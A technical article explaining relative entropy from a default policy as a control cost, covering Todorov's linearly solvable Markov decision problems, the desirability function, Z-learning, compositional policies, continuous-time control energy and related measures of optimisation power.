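# Relative entropy from a default policy as a cost on optimisation: linearly solvable control and bounded agents

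## Background: relative entropy, decision processes and default behaviour

A relative-entropy penalty discourages an agent from departing from what would happen by default. The agent can be anything that chooses, such as a robot's controller, a consumer in an economic model or a language model in training. Whoever sets up the problem specifies a reference probability distribution over what the agent would do, or what would happen around it, if it made no special effort. The agent may choose a different distribution, but it then incurs a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between the two, a quantity from information theory also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

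Emanuel Todorov, a control theorist then at the University of California San Diego, proposed relative entropy from a default policy as a control cost in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). This choice turns a hard class of planning problems into linear ones. The same formula appears in theories of bounded rationality, proposals for limiting powerful optimisers and the training of language models. In all of these settings, one can ask how far an agent penalised for departing from default behaviour can still reshape its environment.

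### Relative entropy

Write P for the agent's chosen behaviour and Q for the reference. Over a set of outcomes x, the relative entropy is

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

When there are two outcomes, and the first has probability p under the agent and r under the reference, *Information Theory with Applications* (Jiang, 2014) gives the relative entropy as p ln(p/r) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−r)). If the reference is a fair coin and the agent biases it to land heads 90% of the time, heads contributes 0.9 × ln 1.8 = 0.529 and tails contributes 0.1 × ln 0.2 = −0.161, so the relative entropy is 0.368 nats.

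Todorov's 2006 paper interprets the log ratio as a price. Before each step, the controller commits to a payment for every possible next state, positive if it has raised that state's probability and negative if it has lowered it. The relative entropy is the expected payment. With the biased coin, the controller pays 0.588 nats on heads and collects 1.609 nats on tails, but it still expects to pay overall because tails has become rare.

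Swapping the two distributions changes the relative entropy, so KL(P||Q) is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the reference is the 90% coin and the agent makes it fair, the relative entropy is 0.511 nats. The average here is always over the agent's own behaviour.

Relative entropy is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the average under P of ln(Q/P) is at most the average of Q/P − 1, which is zero or less. Flipping the sign gives the result. Relative entropy equals zero exactly when P and Q are the same, so an agent that follows the default policy incurs no penalty.

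Relative entropy can also be infinite, because the log ratio is infinite when the agent gives any positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference. No finite reward can offset that penalty. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, counts this as an advantage because it stops the agent from jumping straight to its goal or making physically impossible moves. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, point out that the penalty enforces this restriction automatically.

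Removing outcomes that the reference allows incurs a much smaller relative entropy penalty than adding outcomes it excludes. Forcing a fair coin to land heads every time incurs a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. More generally, if an agent confines itself to a set E of outcomes and keeps the reference's relative odds within E, the penalty is ln(1/Q(E)). The penalty therefore rules out an outcome only if the reference gives it a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gives an outcome a probability of one in a billion, making that outcome certain incurs a penalty of only 20.7 nats.

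### The chain rule

Most agents act more than once, and the reference then covers whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum of log ratios, and averaging that sum under P gives the chain rule: for two processes with the same starting state,

KL(P over trajectories || Q over trajectories) = E_P[ Σₜ KL( P(·|xₜ) || Q(·|xₜ) ) ].

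Here E_P is the average over trajectories the agent's behaviour produces, and P(·|xₜ) is its distribution over the next state given the current one. If a step depends on more of the past, the same formula holds with the whole history in place of xₜ. The relative entropy for ten tosses of the 90% coin is ten times 0.368, or 3.68 nats.

The penalty is averaged over the runs that the agent's own policy produces, so it can be small even if the agent departs drastically from the default in rare situations. An intervention that incurs a penalty of 7 nats, in a situation that arises once in a thousand runs, adds only 0.007 nats to the total.

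### A small decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of choice over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each step, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For example, a machine might be either working or broken, costing its operator 1 per hour in lost output when broken and nothing when working. These state costs are written c(x) here and q(x) in Todorov's papers. Each hour the machine is broken, the operator can either wait, with a 0.2 probability that it recovers by itself, or pay 1 more for a repair, which raises the probability of recovery to 0.8.

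A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. The cost-to-go v(x) is the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve starting from state x. Suppose for now that the problem ends once the machine works again. Waiting takes five hours on average and so costs 5. Repairing costs 2 per hour and takes 1.25 hours on average, for a total of 2.5, so v(broken) = 2.5.

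With two options one can simply compare totals. In larger problems the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time, and the way round this is the Bellman equation:

v(x) = min over actions a of { cost(x, a) + E[ v(x′) ] },

where x′ is the next state. The best total from here is the best sum of an immediate cost and the best total from wherever one lands. For the machine it reads v = min{ 1 + 0.8v, 2 + 0.2v }, and v = 2.5 satisfies it, since the two options then come to 3 and 2.5. The unknown v sits on both sides and underneath a minimum, so solving the equation generally means guessing, improving the guess and repeating. Todorov's charge removes the minimum, and what remains is linear in a transformed quantity, the desirability function z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Todorov's supplementary notes give the Bellman equation in other forms too, for a fixed number of steps, for discounted future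 costs and for the average cost per step of a process that never ends.

Now let the machine run on, with a working machine breaking down in any hour with probability 0.2. The occupancy measure μ of a policy is the long-run share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. It satisfies a balance equation that appears in lecture slides by Todorov (2014), *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*:

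μ(x′) = Σ P(x′|x) μ(x), summing over x,

so the flow of probability into each state matches the share of time spent there. If the operator always waits, the machine is broken half the time. If the operator always repairs, it is broken 20% of the time.

With the waiting policy as the default, we can measure how far the repairing operator departs from it over trajectories or over occupancy. In each broken hour, the chance of recovery is 0.8 under the operator and 0.2 under the default, which gives a relative entropy of 0.832 nats. A fifth of the operator's hours are broken, so the trajectory measure grows by an average of 0.166 nats per hour and reaches roughly 1,460 nats after a year of continuous running. The relative entropy between the two occupancy measures (20/80 for the operator and 50/50 for the default) is 0.193 nats, however long the machine runs. Penalties on trajectories and on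 occupancy can therefore differ greatly for the same behaviour.

### Passive dynamics and base policies

There are two kinds of reference. The first is passive dynamics, the transition probabilities of a system when the agent exerts no control. A penalty for departing from them measures, in Todorov's words, how much an action "pushes the system away from its default behavior". Guan and colleagues suggest thinking of the passive dynamics as what the agent can have without penalty. In one of their examples, a neural prosthesis, the passive dynamics describe how the device moves in its lowest-energy mode with no input from the user, and the penalty represents the energy the user uses to move it differently. In another, a tracker wanders at random over a network by default and is penalised for chasing its targets.

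A base policy is a default rule for choosing actions. Today it is usually a language model before reinforcement learning (training by reward), whose next-word probabilities serve as the reference for the trained model. The agent and the base policy act in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the log ratio for a trajectory, leaving only the action probabilities.

The relative entropy of a repair depends on the kind of reference used. It is 0.832 nats against the passive dynamics of the unattended machine, but infinite against a base policy of always waiting, because that policy never repairs. If the base policy repairs in one broken hour out of ten, the relative entropy of always repairing is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, per broken hour.

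### Costs, utilities and the price of a nat

Control theorists minimise costs, while economists and machine-learning researchers maximise utility or reward. To translate, let U be the utility of an outcome and β the price, in units of utility, of one nat of departure. The agent maximises

E_P[U] − β KL(P||Q).

Dividing by β and reversing the sign gives the equivalent problem of minimising E_P[−U/β] + KL(P||Q). This is Todorov's form, in which the KL term has coefficient 1 and the cost of an outcome is −U/β. Utility and β affect the solution only through the ratio U/β, so doubling β has the same effect as halving every utility. Work on bounded rationality often uses 1/β instead, called the inverse temperature.

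For a single choice, the best P is the tilted distribution, which is the reference reweighted by exp(U/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Todorov's 2009 paper illustrates this with a fair coin that has a state cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Keeping the coin fair gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time removes the state cost but adds a relative entropy of 0.693. The total cost is lowest when heads has probability 0.27. It is then about 0.38, of which 0.11 is relative entropy. The best behaviour is still random, as it generally is in Todorov's framework.

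If the penalty weight were a tenth as large, heads would come up about once in 22,000 tosses. A penalty discourages departures from the default without ruling out any size of departure, and a large enough utility will outweigh it. Alternatively, the agent can maximise utility within a relative-entropy budget, which is a hard cap on the number of nats.

### Optimisation power

Relative entropy measures how much behaviour has changed. Working out how much an agent can achieve with that change also requires a measure of achievement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and its risks, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the negative logarithm of the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one the agent achieved. The second-best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, so reaching it scores 2 bits,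 or 1.39 nats. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they seldom are. Yudkowsky therefore allows a prior measure that describes how probable outcomes are without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Optimisation power then measures how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would have been by default. If the default distribution is also the reference Q, optimisation power equals the minimum relative entropy needed to guarantee an outcome at least that good. Guaranteeing an outcome in the top millionth requires a relative entropy of at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, which is the same 20 bits.

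Optimisation power and relative entropy do not always coincide. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the power of an action as the average over its possible outcomes, so even the default behaviour has some power. With eight equally likely outcomes, its average is about 1.09 bits from luck alone, while its relative entropy is zero. Optimisation power also depends only on rank, so the second-best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 post describes a way to include utilities by measuring each outcome against the worst one, but shows that adding a sufficiently bad outcome with zero probability can then make the score arbitrarily low.

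Neither measure depends on the stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, with no way of knowing its current setting. If the two settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the good one takes one bit of optimisation power and 0.693 nats of relative entropy, the same as forcing the result of a fair coin toss that nobody has bet on.

Both measures also depend heavily on the choice of default. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter argued that working out the default distribution is essentially the whole problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure of optimisation has to account for that difference. Another objected that an observer who could predict everything would find nothing improbable and so would see no optimisers. A defender replied that the measure is meant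 to be relative to a prior that assumes no optimiser is present. That reply seems right but incomplete, because someone still has to say what would happen without an optimiser, and whoever chooses Q for a relative-entropy penalty has to do the same.

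## Todorov's control problem and why it becomes linear

In an ordinary decision process the agent picks from a list of actions, and each action brings its own fixed transition probabilities. Todorov dropped the list. In his linearly solvable Markov decision process (LMDP), the agent in state x chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. He writes u(x′|x) for the agent's distribution (P above), p(x′|x) for the passive dynamics (Q above) and q(x) for the state cost. Each step costs

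q(x) + KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) ),

and the agent minimises the expected total until it reaches a goal state, where the process ends. A goal can carry a final cost of its own, which is zero in the simplest problems.

If departures from p carried no penalty and every state were open to the agent, it would move to the lowest-cost state in a single step with probability one, and there would be nothing to plan. The infinite penalty on transitions that p rules out prevents this, so the agent has to reach a distant goal through the states in between. If that infinite penalty stayed but shifting probability among the allowed transitions were not penalised, the agent would move with certainty to whichever reachable state had the lowest cost-to-go, as in ordinary shortest-path planning.

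In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) describe the key restriction on such problems as interchangeability, meaning that anything the controller can bring about could also happen by chance, however rarely.

### From the Bellman equation to a linear one

The Bellman equation for this problem is

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { Σ u(x′|x) log( u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ) + Σ u(x′|x) v(x′) }.

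The minimum now ranges over a continuum of distributions, which looks harder than choosing from a short list. It turns out to be easier, because both sums are averages under the same u and can merge into one. The desirability function z(x) = exp(−v(x)) is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), the expression in braces becomes

Σ u(x′|x) log( u(x′|x) / ( p(x′|x) z(x′) ) ).

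This would be the relative entropy of u from p·z if p·z summed to one. It sums instead to

G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′),

which is the average desirability of the next state when the agent leaves the system alone. Dividing p·z by G(x) turns it into a proper distribution. The division also leaves a correction of −log G(x), which does not depend on u because the probabilities in u sum to one. The Bellman equation is now

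v(x) = q(x) − log G(x) + min over u of KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) z(·) / G(x) ).

The minimum is zero, and the agent attains it by making the two distributions equal:

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G(x).

This is the tilted distribution again, with −v(x′) as the utility of landing in x′. What remains is v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), and exponentiating the negative of both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

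The equation no longer contains a minimum, and z appears only to the first power. At a goal with no final cost, z equals 1, so there is one linear equation for each remaining state. Policy iteration, a standard way of solving decision processes, solves a linear system of the same size to evaluate each policy, then improves the policy and repeats. Todorov's 2009 paper therefore equates the work of solving an LMDP with half a step of policy iteration.

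Repeated multiplication also solves the equation. The solver starts with z = 1 everywhere and repeatedly replaces z with the equation's right-hand side. Todorov proved that this always converges, at an exponential rate. Convergence is faster when state costs are high or when the passive dynamics often reach a goal. In his simulations on random problems, the number of iterations did not grow systematically with the number of states.

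The optimal policy multiplies each default probability by z(x′), which does not depend on the current state x, and rescales the results to sum to one. In the 2006 paper's language of payments, the agent offers log z(x′) − log G(x) nats for landing in x′. This amount is positive if x′ is better than the default average and negative if it is worse, in which case the agent receives the payment. Every transition that p allows stays possible if the next state has some route to a goal, because z is then positive.

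### Two worked examples

For the coin that costs 1 on heads and nothing on tails, z(heads) = exp(−1) = 0.368 and z(tails) = 1. Multiplying each by the default probability of ½ gives 0.184 and 0.5, which sum to G = 0.684. The best probability of heads is 0.184/0.684 = 0.27, and the total cost is −ln 0.684 = 0.38. These match the earlier figures for this coin, but this method uses one division instead of a search.

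Planning ahead needs more than one state. Take a chain of three, with state 3 as the goal. By default, state 1 stays put or moves to state 2, and state 2 falls back to state 1 or moves on to the goal, all with probability ½. Every step from a non-goal state costs 1. The linear equations are

z₁ = exp(−1) ( ½ z₁ + ½ z₂ ) and z₂ = exp(−1) ( ½ z₁ + ½ ).

The solution is z₁ ≈ 0.043 and z₂ ≈ 0.192, so the costs-to-go are v₁ ≈ 3.14 and v₂ ≈ 1.65. In state 2, the agent weights the goal by 1 and state 1 by 0.043, so it steps to the goal with probability 1/1.043 = 0.96. In state 1, it moves forward with probability 0.82.

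From state 1, the uncontrolled chain takes six steps on average to reach the goal, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 6. Forcing every step forward takes two steps but adds a relative entropy of ln 2 per step, for a total cost of 3.39. The optimal agent takes 2.32 steps on average and adds 0.82 nats of relative entropy, which gives the expected cost of 3.14.

These numbers depend strongly on β, the weight on each nat of relative entropy. For general β, the same equations hold with every state cost divided by β and with z = exp(−v/β). If β is 10, the agent in state 2 steps to the goal with probability 0.63, not far above the default of one half. If β is 0.1, it steps away from the goal only about once in two billion moves from that state.

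### Why the optimum is random

When relative entropy has a weight of 1, the agent in state 2 still falls back 4% of the time, even though falling back is the worse outcome, because a small chance of falling back reduces relative entropy by more than it raises the expected cost. Suppose the agent always steps to the goal, and then lets one step in a thousand go the other way. Each slip adds 3.14 to the cost, or 0.003 on average, while the relative entropy falls by 0.008. The reduction per unit of slip probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so no finite difference in cost can justify ruling out a transition altogether. The optimal probability of a slip is 0.041, where the two effects balance.

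The agent does not value randomness for its own sake. If p makes a transition certain, the agent leaves it certain, and if all the next states are equally desirable, it keeps the randomness in p.

The same trade-off gives the agent a preference for states with many routes to the goal. Written in terms of v, the linear equation is

v(x) = q(x) − log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)).

Dvijotham and Todorov call this kind of expression a soft minimum. Unlike an ordinary minimum, which depends only on the best next state, it also depends on how likely good next states are under the default policy.

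Todorov illustrates this with a random walk on a small graph where each step costs 1. At one state it does not matter which path the agent takes, so it follows the passive dynamics and incurs no relative entropy. Its cost-to-go is 2, the length of the shortest path. At another state the agent has to steer, which adds 0.6 and brings the cost-to-go to 2.6 in Todorov's slides. He describes the difference as a built-in preference for error tolerance, because a state from which a stray step does little harm has a lower cost-to-go than one that requires precision.

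The preference depends on the default policy as well as on the world. If the default policy chooses uniformly among exits, adding eight dead ends to a junction with one good exit and one bad one raises the control cost of taking the good exit from 0.69 to 2.30 nats, although the path to the goal stays the same length.

### Tilting whole runs

The linear equation gives z(x) in terms of z at the next state, which in turn depends on z at the state after that. Substituting repeatedly until every run has reached a goal leaves

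z(x) = E_p[ exp(−total state cost) ],

an average over runs of the system with no control at all. In the three-state chain, half of the uncontrolled runs from state 2 go straight to the goal. They contribute ½ exp(−1) = 0.184 to z₂, and all the longer runs together contribute only 0.008.

Under optimal control, the probability of a run is therefore its default probability times exp(−state cost of the run), divided by z at the starting state. The agent can produce this tilted distribution over complete runs by choosing one step at a time because relative entropy obeys a chain rule.

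The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the passive dynamics as the prior over runs and exp(−cost) as the likelihood of the evidence. Dvijotham and Todorov point out that the minimisation behind the LMDP had already appeared in statistics as a way to characterise the Bayesian posterior.

An observer can also infer an agent's costs from its behaviour, because the ratio of the agent's transition probabilities to the default ones is proportional to z(x′). Todorov's method estimates v by minimising a convex function of the observed transitions, then computes the state costs from the linear equation. It requires the passive dynamics p and assumes that the agent is optimal. An observer with the wrong p would attribute part of the default behaviour to the agent's goals.

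### Other ways of adding up costs

Not every task ends at a goal. The table gives the equation for z under each of the usual ways of adding up costs.

| Costs added up | Equation for z | How to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Until a goal is reached | z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′\|x) z(x′) | One linear system |
| Over a fixed number of steps | zₜ(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′\|x) zₜ₊₁(x′) | Work backwards from the last step |
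| On average per step, for ever | λ z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′\|x) z(x′) | Find the largest eigenvalue λ |
| With discount factor α | z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′\|x) z(x′)^α | Iterate, since the equation is not linear |

In the average-cost problem the total cost is infinite, so the agent minimises the average cost per step. Solving the problem means finding an eigenvector z and its eigenvalue λ, and the lowest achievable average cost is −log λ. Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the passive dynamics can get from any state to any other and do not cycle with a fixed period. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one positive eigenvector, up to scale, and that its eigenvalue is the largest.

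Left alone, the machine from the earlier example breaks down and recovers with the same hourly probability of 0.2. An LMDP agent may change both probabilities. The largest eigenvalue is 0.828, so the best average cost is 0.189 per hour, against 0.5 with no control. The agent cuts the breakdown probability to 0.033 and raises the recovery probability to 0.64, which leaves the machine broken 4.9% of the time. The remaining 0.140 of the hourly cost is relative entropy, and more than four-fifths of it comes from preventing breakdowns while the machine is working. An operator who can only repair the machine cannot lower the breakdown probability, and this difference between choosing probabilities and choosing actions matters for most real applications.

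The same matrix also gives the occupancy measure, which is the share of time spent in each state. Todorov's slides show that this share is the product of z and the corresponding eigenvector of the transposed matrix, scaled so that the shares sum to one. Later methods learn such eigenvectors from experience when the matrix is too large to write down. *EVAL* (2025) does so for average-reward problems with an entropy penalty. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) applies the same mathematics, which it describes as an extension of Todorov's framework, to agents that try to visit as many different states and actions as possible.

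Neu and Gómez also studied the case where the state costs change arbitrarily from round to round and the agent sees them only afterwards. They measured the agent's regret, its extra total cost compared with the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. The simplest strategy is to adopt the policy that would have been optimal for the average of the costs so far, which fails badly in many learning problems. In an LMDP, its regret over T rounds grows only as the square of log T, whereas Guan and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of roughly T^(3/4). After a million rounds, those expressions are about 190 and 32,000, leaving out constants that depend on the passive dynamics. The regret grows so slowly because the penalty makes the optimal policy change smoothly as the costs change. The result requires the agent to know the passive dynamics exactly.

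Discounting makes the equation for z nonlinear. If the agent weights future costs by a fraction α, the next state contributes α v(x′) to the Bellman equation, and z(x′) becomes z(x′) to the power α. The agent can still find its best transition probabilities by tilting, and Todorov observed that repeated substitution converged quickly in practice. But Dvijotham and Todorov leave discounted problems out of their review because of the nonlinearity. This gap matters because reinforcement learning relies widely on discounting.

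### Mixing solutions

Linear equations have the convenient property that a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, used this to build the optimal policy for a new task out of policies for old ones. The tasks must share their passive dynamics, state costs and goal states, and may differ only in the final costs at the goals. If the new final cost g satisfies

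exp(−g(x)) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−gᵢ(x))

at every goal, for some weights wᵢ, then the new desirability is z(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ(x) at every state.

A corridor has two rooms and an exit at each end. By default, a walker goes left or right with equal probability, and each step costs 1. If only the left exit is acceptable, the desirability is 0.190 in the left room and 0.035 in the right room. If only the right exit is acceptable, these values are swapped. If both exits are acceptable, the desirability is the sum of the two solutions, 0.225 in each room, so there is no new equation to solve. If leaving on the right carries a final cost of 2, the right-exit solution is multiplied by exp(−2) = 0.135 before the two are added.

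The optimal policies also mix, but with weights that vary from state to state. Policy i gets a share proportional to wᵢzᵢ(x), so it has more influence in states that are good for its own task. In the left room of the corridor, the walker who may use either exit follows the left-exit policy with weight 0.84 and the right-exit policy with weight 0.16. The combined final cost is a soft minimum of the component costs, so the rule suits tasks of the form "reach this or that" but not tasks that require both.

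Todorov tested the method on a simplified two-joint model of a human arm. The model had around 20 million discrete states, and the solver took about 30 iterations and under two minutes of computing time. He then mixed the policies for reaching two targets. The combined controller moved the hand to one target or the other depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand off course. He called these results preliminary.

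More recent work in reinforcement learning stores the reusable part of the solution as a matrix. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies one such matrix, the default representation, which the neuroscientists Piray and Daw had used to explain habits and replanning. Once an agent has learned this matrix, it can adjust to new rewards at the goals with only a matrix multiplication, but it has to relearn the matrix if the rewards along the way change, because the matrix depends on them.

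Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, store a smaller matrix, with one row per non-goal state and one column per goal. For the corridor it would contain the four numbers above, 0.190 and 0.035 in each column. They also state a condition that Todorov's formulation assumes without stating, which is that some policy over the available actions can produce the tilted transition probabilities. Deterministic environments satisfy this condition.

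### Shortest paths on the internet

An LMDP can also approximate problems that contain no relative entropy. To find shortest paths in a graph, Todorov took a random walk as the passive dynamics and assigned a cost ρ to every step before the destination. Departing from the random walk adds a relative entropy cost of at most the logarithm of the number of neighbours per step. As ρ grows, the step costs dominate, and v(x)/ρ approaches the number of steps on the shortest path. In the three-state chain with ρ = 10, v₁/ρ is 2.14, and rounding down gives the correct distance of 2.

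Todorov's 2009 paper tests this on a map of internet routers from 2003, with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. The true distances to the chosen destination ranged from 1 to 15 steps. With ρ = 40, every approximate distance exceeded the true one by less than 1, so rounding down gave the true distance in every case. The method ran about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same problem, with both programs equally optimised.

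Rounding fails if the relative entropy along a path adds up to more than ρ, so ρ cannot be too small. It also cannot be too large, because the desirability z would then be too small for a computer to represent. With ρ = 40, a router 15 steps away has a desirability below exp(−600), or about 10⁻²⁶¹, and standard double-precision arithmetic underflows near 10⁻³⁰⁸. Todorov repeated the test 500 times for each of ten values of ρ between 25 and 70, with one to five random destinations each time, and found a comfortable range in which neither error occurred.

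The fivefold speed-up is less impressive than it sounds because it was measured against dynamic programming, not dedicated shortest-path algorithms. Todorov suspected that those algorithms would be slower than his method, but acknowledged that a thorough comparison remained to be done. When every link counts the same, breadth-first search finds exact distances in time proportional to the size of the graph, with no ρ to tune. The test does show that the linear equation remains accurate on a large, irregular network, and that a small enough weight on relative entropy brings back ordinary optimisation. Todorov's 2006 paper also describes how to embed more general decision problems in an LMDP.

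### Z-learning

All of these methods require the agent to know p and q. Z-learning, which Todorov introduced in the same paper, estimates z from experience instead. The agent watches the system move from x to x′, notes the state cost q(x), and updates its estimate:

ẑ(x) ← (1 − η) ẑ(x) + η exp(−q(x)) ẑ(x′).

The learning rate η shrinks over time. In the three-state chain, a transition from state 2 to the goal gives a target of exp(−1) × 1 = 0.368, and a transition back to state 1 gives exp(−1) × 0.043 = 0.016. By default each happens half the time, so the estimate settles at the average of the two targets, 0.192, which is the correct z₂. Esterhuysen and Jonsson proved that this kind of update for their matrix converges if the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.

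In Z-learning, the agent learns the optimal cost-to-go while the system follows its passive dynamics. It stores one number per state and never needs to try out the optimal policy or measure a control cost. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, can also learn about the best policy while following another one, but it has to store a value for every combination of state and action and take a minimum over actions at each update.

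Todorov compared Z-learning with Q-learning on a matched pair of problems. In the 2009 version, an agent moves around a grid with obstacles, with at most nine possible next states including the current one, and every step costs 1 until it reaches the goal. This is already an LMDP, so Z-learning applies directly. For Q-learning, Todorov built an ordinary decision process in which one action per state had exactly the optimal transition probabilities u*. The other actions had the same probabilities shifted round to favour different neighbours, and all the actions cost the same, so the two problems had identical costs-to-go. He tuned the learning rates by hand for each method and repeated each simulation ten times.

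Z-learning produced more accurate estimates than Q-learning, and the resulting behaviour had a lower cost. In the earlier 2006 experiment, the two methods converged equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning converged faster only on a larger one.

The design of the comparison favours Z-learning. The task was built to fit the LMDP class, and Q-learning had to learn up to nine values for each state, while Z-learning had to learn one. Q-learning also works on problems outside this class, where Z-learning has no guarantee. So the experiments support the fairly narrow claim that an agent gains by exploiting LMDP structure when a problem has it. Jonsson and Gómez (2016), in *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, extended the method to tasks that divide into subtasks. They report that it clearly beat the leading alternatives on two standard tests, one with a taxi and one with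 an automated guided vehicle.

Learning from uncontrolled behaviour is slow if the passive dynamics rarely reach the low-cost states, because the agent then rarely sees the transitions that matter most to z. A greedy version of Z-learning follows the policy û that looks best so far, and corrects for sampling from û instead of p by multiplying each sample by p(x′|x)/û(x′|x). On the grid, this learned faster than passive observation, but the correction requires a model of p, which plain Z-learning does not need. Todorov suggested that the agent could learn this model as it goes, and left that extension for later work.

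## Continuous time and the penalty as control energy

The systems described so far jump from state to state. A robot arm or a boat moves continuously, and its controller applies forces instead of choosing transition probabilities. As long as the system is noisy, relative entropy still measures how far the controller departs from the default, and it takes the form of an effort cost that engineers already used.

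### The relative entropy of a push

Todorov describes the motion by the equation

dx = a(x) dt + B(x)( u dt + σ dω ).

The drift a(x) describes how the system moves by itself, u is the control, and ω is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. σ sets the strength of the noise, and B(x) determines how forces change the state. For a point mass m whose state is its position and velocity, B is zero for the position and 1/m for the velocity, so the control and the noise both act as forces. Setting u to zero gives the passive dynamics.

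Over a short time h, in one dimension, the next state has a Gaussian distribution. Without control its mean is x + ha and its variance is hσ²B². A push moves the mean by hBu and leaves the variance alone. For two Gaussians with the same variance s² and means a distance d apart, the log ratio at a point y units from the passive mean is (2dy − d²)/(2s²). Under the controlled distribution y averages d, so the relative entropy is d²/(2s²). Substituting d = hBu and s² = hσ²B² gives

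KL = h u² / (2σ²).

B cancels out, and with several forces u² becomes ‖u‖², the sum of their squares. By the chain rule, the relative entropy of a whole run is the expected integral of ‖u‖²/(2σ²) over time, and Girsanov's theorem makes this rigorous. Engineers call the integral of squared control "control energy", though it need not equal mechanical work.

When there is no drift and B is 1, a constant push u over a time T moves the system by uT, while noise spreads it with a standard deviation of σ√T. The penalty is half the square of the ratio of the shift to this standard deviation, so a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 nats and a shift of three adds 4.5.

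Pushing the system slowly adds a much smaller penalty than pushing it the same distance quickly. Moving it a distance D in time T adds D²/(2σ²T) nats. With σ = 1, a move of 10 units adds 50 nats if it takes one second and 0.5 nats if it takes 100 seconds. If no force pulls the system back, an agent that acts slowly can therefore produce a large change with a small penalty.

### How noise sets the price of effort

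Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same push. A push of u = 1 for one second adds 0.5 nats when σ is 1, 2 nats when σ is 0.5 and 50 nats when σ is 0.1. As σ approaches zero the penalty grows without limit, because without noise only one path is possible under the reference, and any push moves the system off it.

Unlike the relative entropy penalty, a boat's fuel use does not fall when the wind is gusting. If the fuel used is ½Ru², an engineer can match it by setting β to Rσ² per nat, but β must then change whenever the noise does. With several forces, the same β applies to all of them. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, states that the matrix of effort weights must therefore be proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. If gusts disturb the boat sideways with σ = 1 and lengthwise with σ = 0.1, forward thrust must be penalised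 100 times as heavily as the same sideways thrust, regardless of how much fuel the engine uses in each direction.

The noise must also enter the system only where the control does. For instance, when the controller sets an acceleration, noise may disturb the velocity but not the position directly. Todorov considers this a significant limitation because it rules out disturbances that the controls cannot counter directly. He suggests partly remedying the coupling between noise and effort by raising the state costs as well, as far as numerical underflow allows.

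### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Write vₓ and vₓₓ for the first and second derivatives of the cost-to-go. Over a short time h, the expected cost-to-go changes by h(a + Bu)vₓ because of the motion and by ½hσ²B²vₓₓ because of the noise. Dividing the Bellman equation by h leaves

0 = min over u of { q + u²/(2σ²) + (a + Bu) vₓ + ½σ²B² vₓₓ }.

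The expression in braces is quadratic in u and reaches its minimum at u* = −σ²B vₓ. This control pushes the state towards lower cost-to-go, and it is stronger where the cost-to-go is steeper or the noise is larger. Substituting u* into the equation gives the term −½σ²B²vₓ², which makes the equation nonlinear.

The desirability function removes that term. If v = −log z, then vₓ = −zₓ/z and vₓₓ = −zₓₓ/z + (zₓ/z)². The noise term now contributes +½σ²B²(zₓ/z)² and the control term contributes the same quantity with a minus sign. They cancel, and multiplying the rest by −z gives

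q z = a zₓ + ½σ²B² zₓₓ,

which is linear in z. The cancellation depends on the same σ² appearing in the noise and in the price of effort, which is why the method needs the two to be coupled.

A force can only shift the Gaussian, whereas the agent in an LMDP can choose any distribution. Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, explains why this restriction makes no difference in continuous time. Over a very short step, the passive distribution is so narrow that v is almost linear across it, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only shifts its mean.

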